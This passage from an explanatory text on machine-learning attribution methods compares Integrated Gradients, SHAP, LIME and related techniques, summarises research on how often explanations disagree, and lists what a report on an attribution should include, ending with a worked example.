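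Katakam then used two real data sets, one on income and the other on credit card defaults. For each method, he averaged the attributions over the training data, replaced the highest-ranked features with their means and retrained the network. If accuracy falls faster, that indicates a better ranking. Retraining avoids testing a network on inputs unlike those it was trained on, but the test measures how important features are across the data set, not how well a method explains a single prediction.

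The score is the area under the accuracy curve, so lower is better. IG had the lowest score on the income data, 0.3940 against 0.3974 for SHAP. On the credit data, SHAP scored lower than IG, 0.3755 against 0.3813. These gaps are too small to justify preferring either method.

### When explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees mainly compared the top-ranked features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the numerical values from different methods were not directly comparable. However, IG and Shapley values computed with the same baseline and output are comparable, because both methods divide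 the same total among the features.

The authors then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, IG and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They used two tabular data sets, one set of news articles and one of photographs. On the tabular data they applied the four gradient-based methods only to logistic regression and neural networks, because their tree models had no gradients.

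One data set, COMPAS, contained seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. Kernel SHAP could evaluate all 128 coalitions of these features, and IG used 1,500 steps, so numerical error is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement between the two methods. IG agreed strongly with gradient times input but not with the plain gradient, which is expected because the plain gradient measures how fast the output changes with a feature, not how much the feature contributes to the output.

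Disagreement was greater for the news articles. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10 per cent of the 11 highest-ranked words had the same rank under both methods. For the photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90 on large image regions, whereas IG and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels. The two pairs differ in method as well as feature size, so the contrast does not measure the effect of feature size alone.

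In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7 per cent of the time and gradient times input 7.0 per cent of the time. Their reasons included the method's theory or publication date, a better match with intuition, and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14 who had encountered such disagreements at work, half relied on personal rules of thumb and another 36 per cent described no way of resolving them.

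Sarpong and Commey propose a more systematic procedure. The user first confirms that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares their baselines and value functions, and finally estimates each method's numerical error with a larger calculation. Only a difference that remains after these steps, such as the one between IG and Shapley values for Model B, is a real disagreement between the methods.

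### What to report

Sarpong and Commey provide a checklist of ten items for studies that use attributions. For a single explanation, the essential information fits into six:

- the model and the exact output, such as a probability or the score before conversion to a probability
- the features, including any merging, and whether the display shows signs or only absolute values
- the baseline or baselines, and for Shapley values the value function
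- the method, including the path for IG or the way of sampling coalitions for Shapley values
- the number of steps or samples, the completeness gap and the variation between repeated runs
- the results of the other checks and any known weakness, such as strongly correlated features.

The full checklist also covers which axioms the method satisfies and whether the attributions change when random weights replace the trained ones. Attributions that barely change reveal little about what the model has learned.

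For Model B, a short report could read: "The attributions (10, −2, 8) divide the difference between f = 17 at (3, 2, 1) and f = 1 at a baseline of zeros. We computed them with Integrated Gradients, using 50 midpoints on the straight line from the baseline to the input, and the completeness gap was about 0.001. Setting x3 to zero lowers the output by 12, not by its attribution of 8, because x3 interacts with x1. With a baseline of ones, the attributions are (12, −1, 0)."
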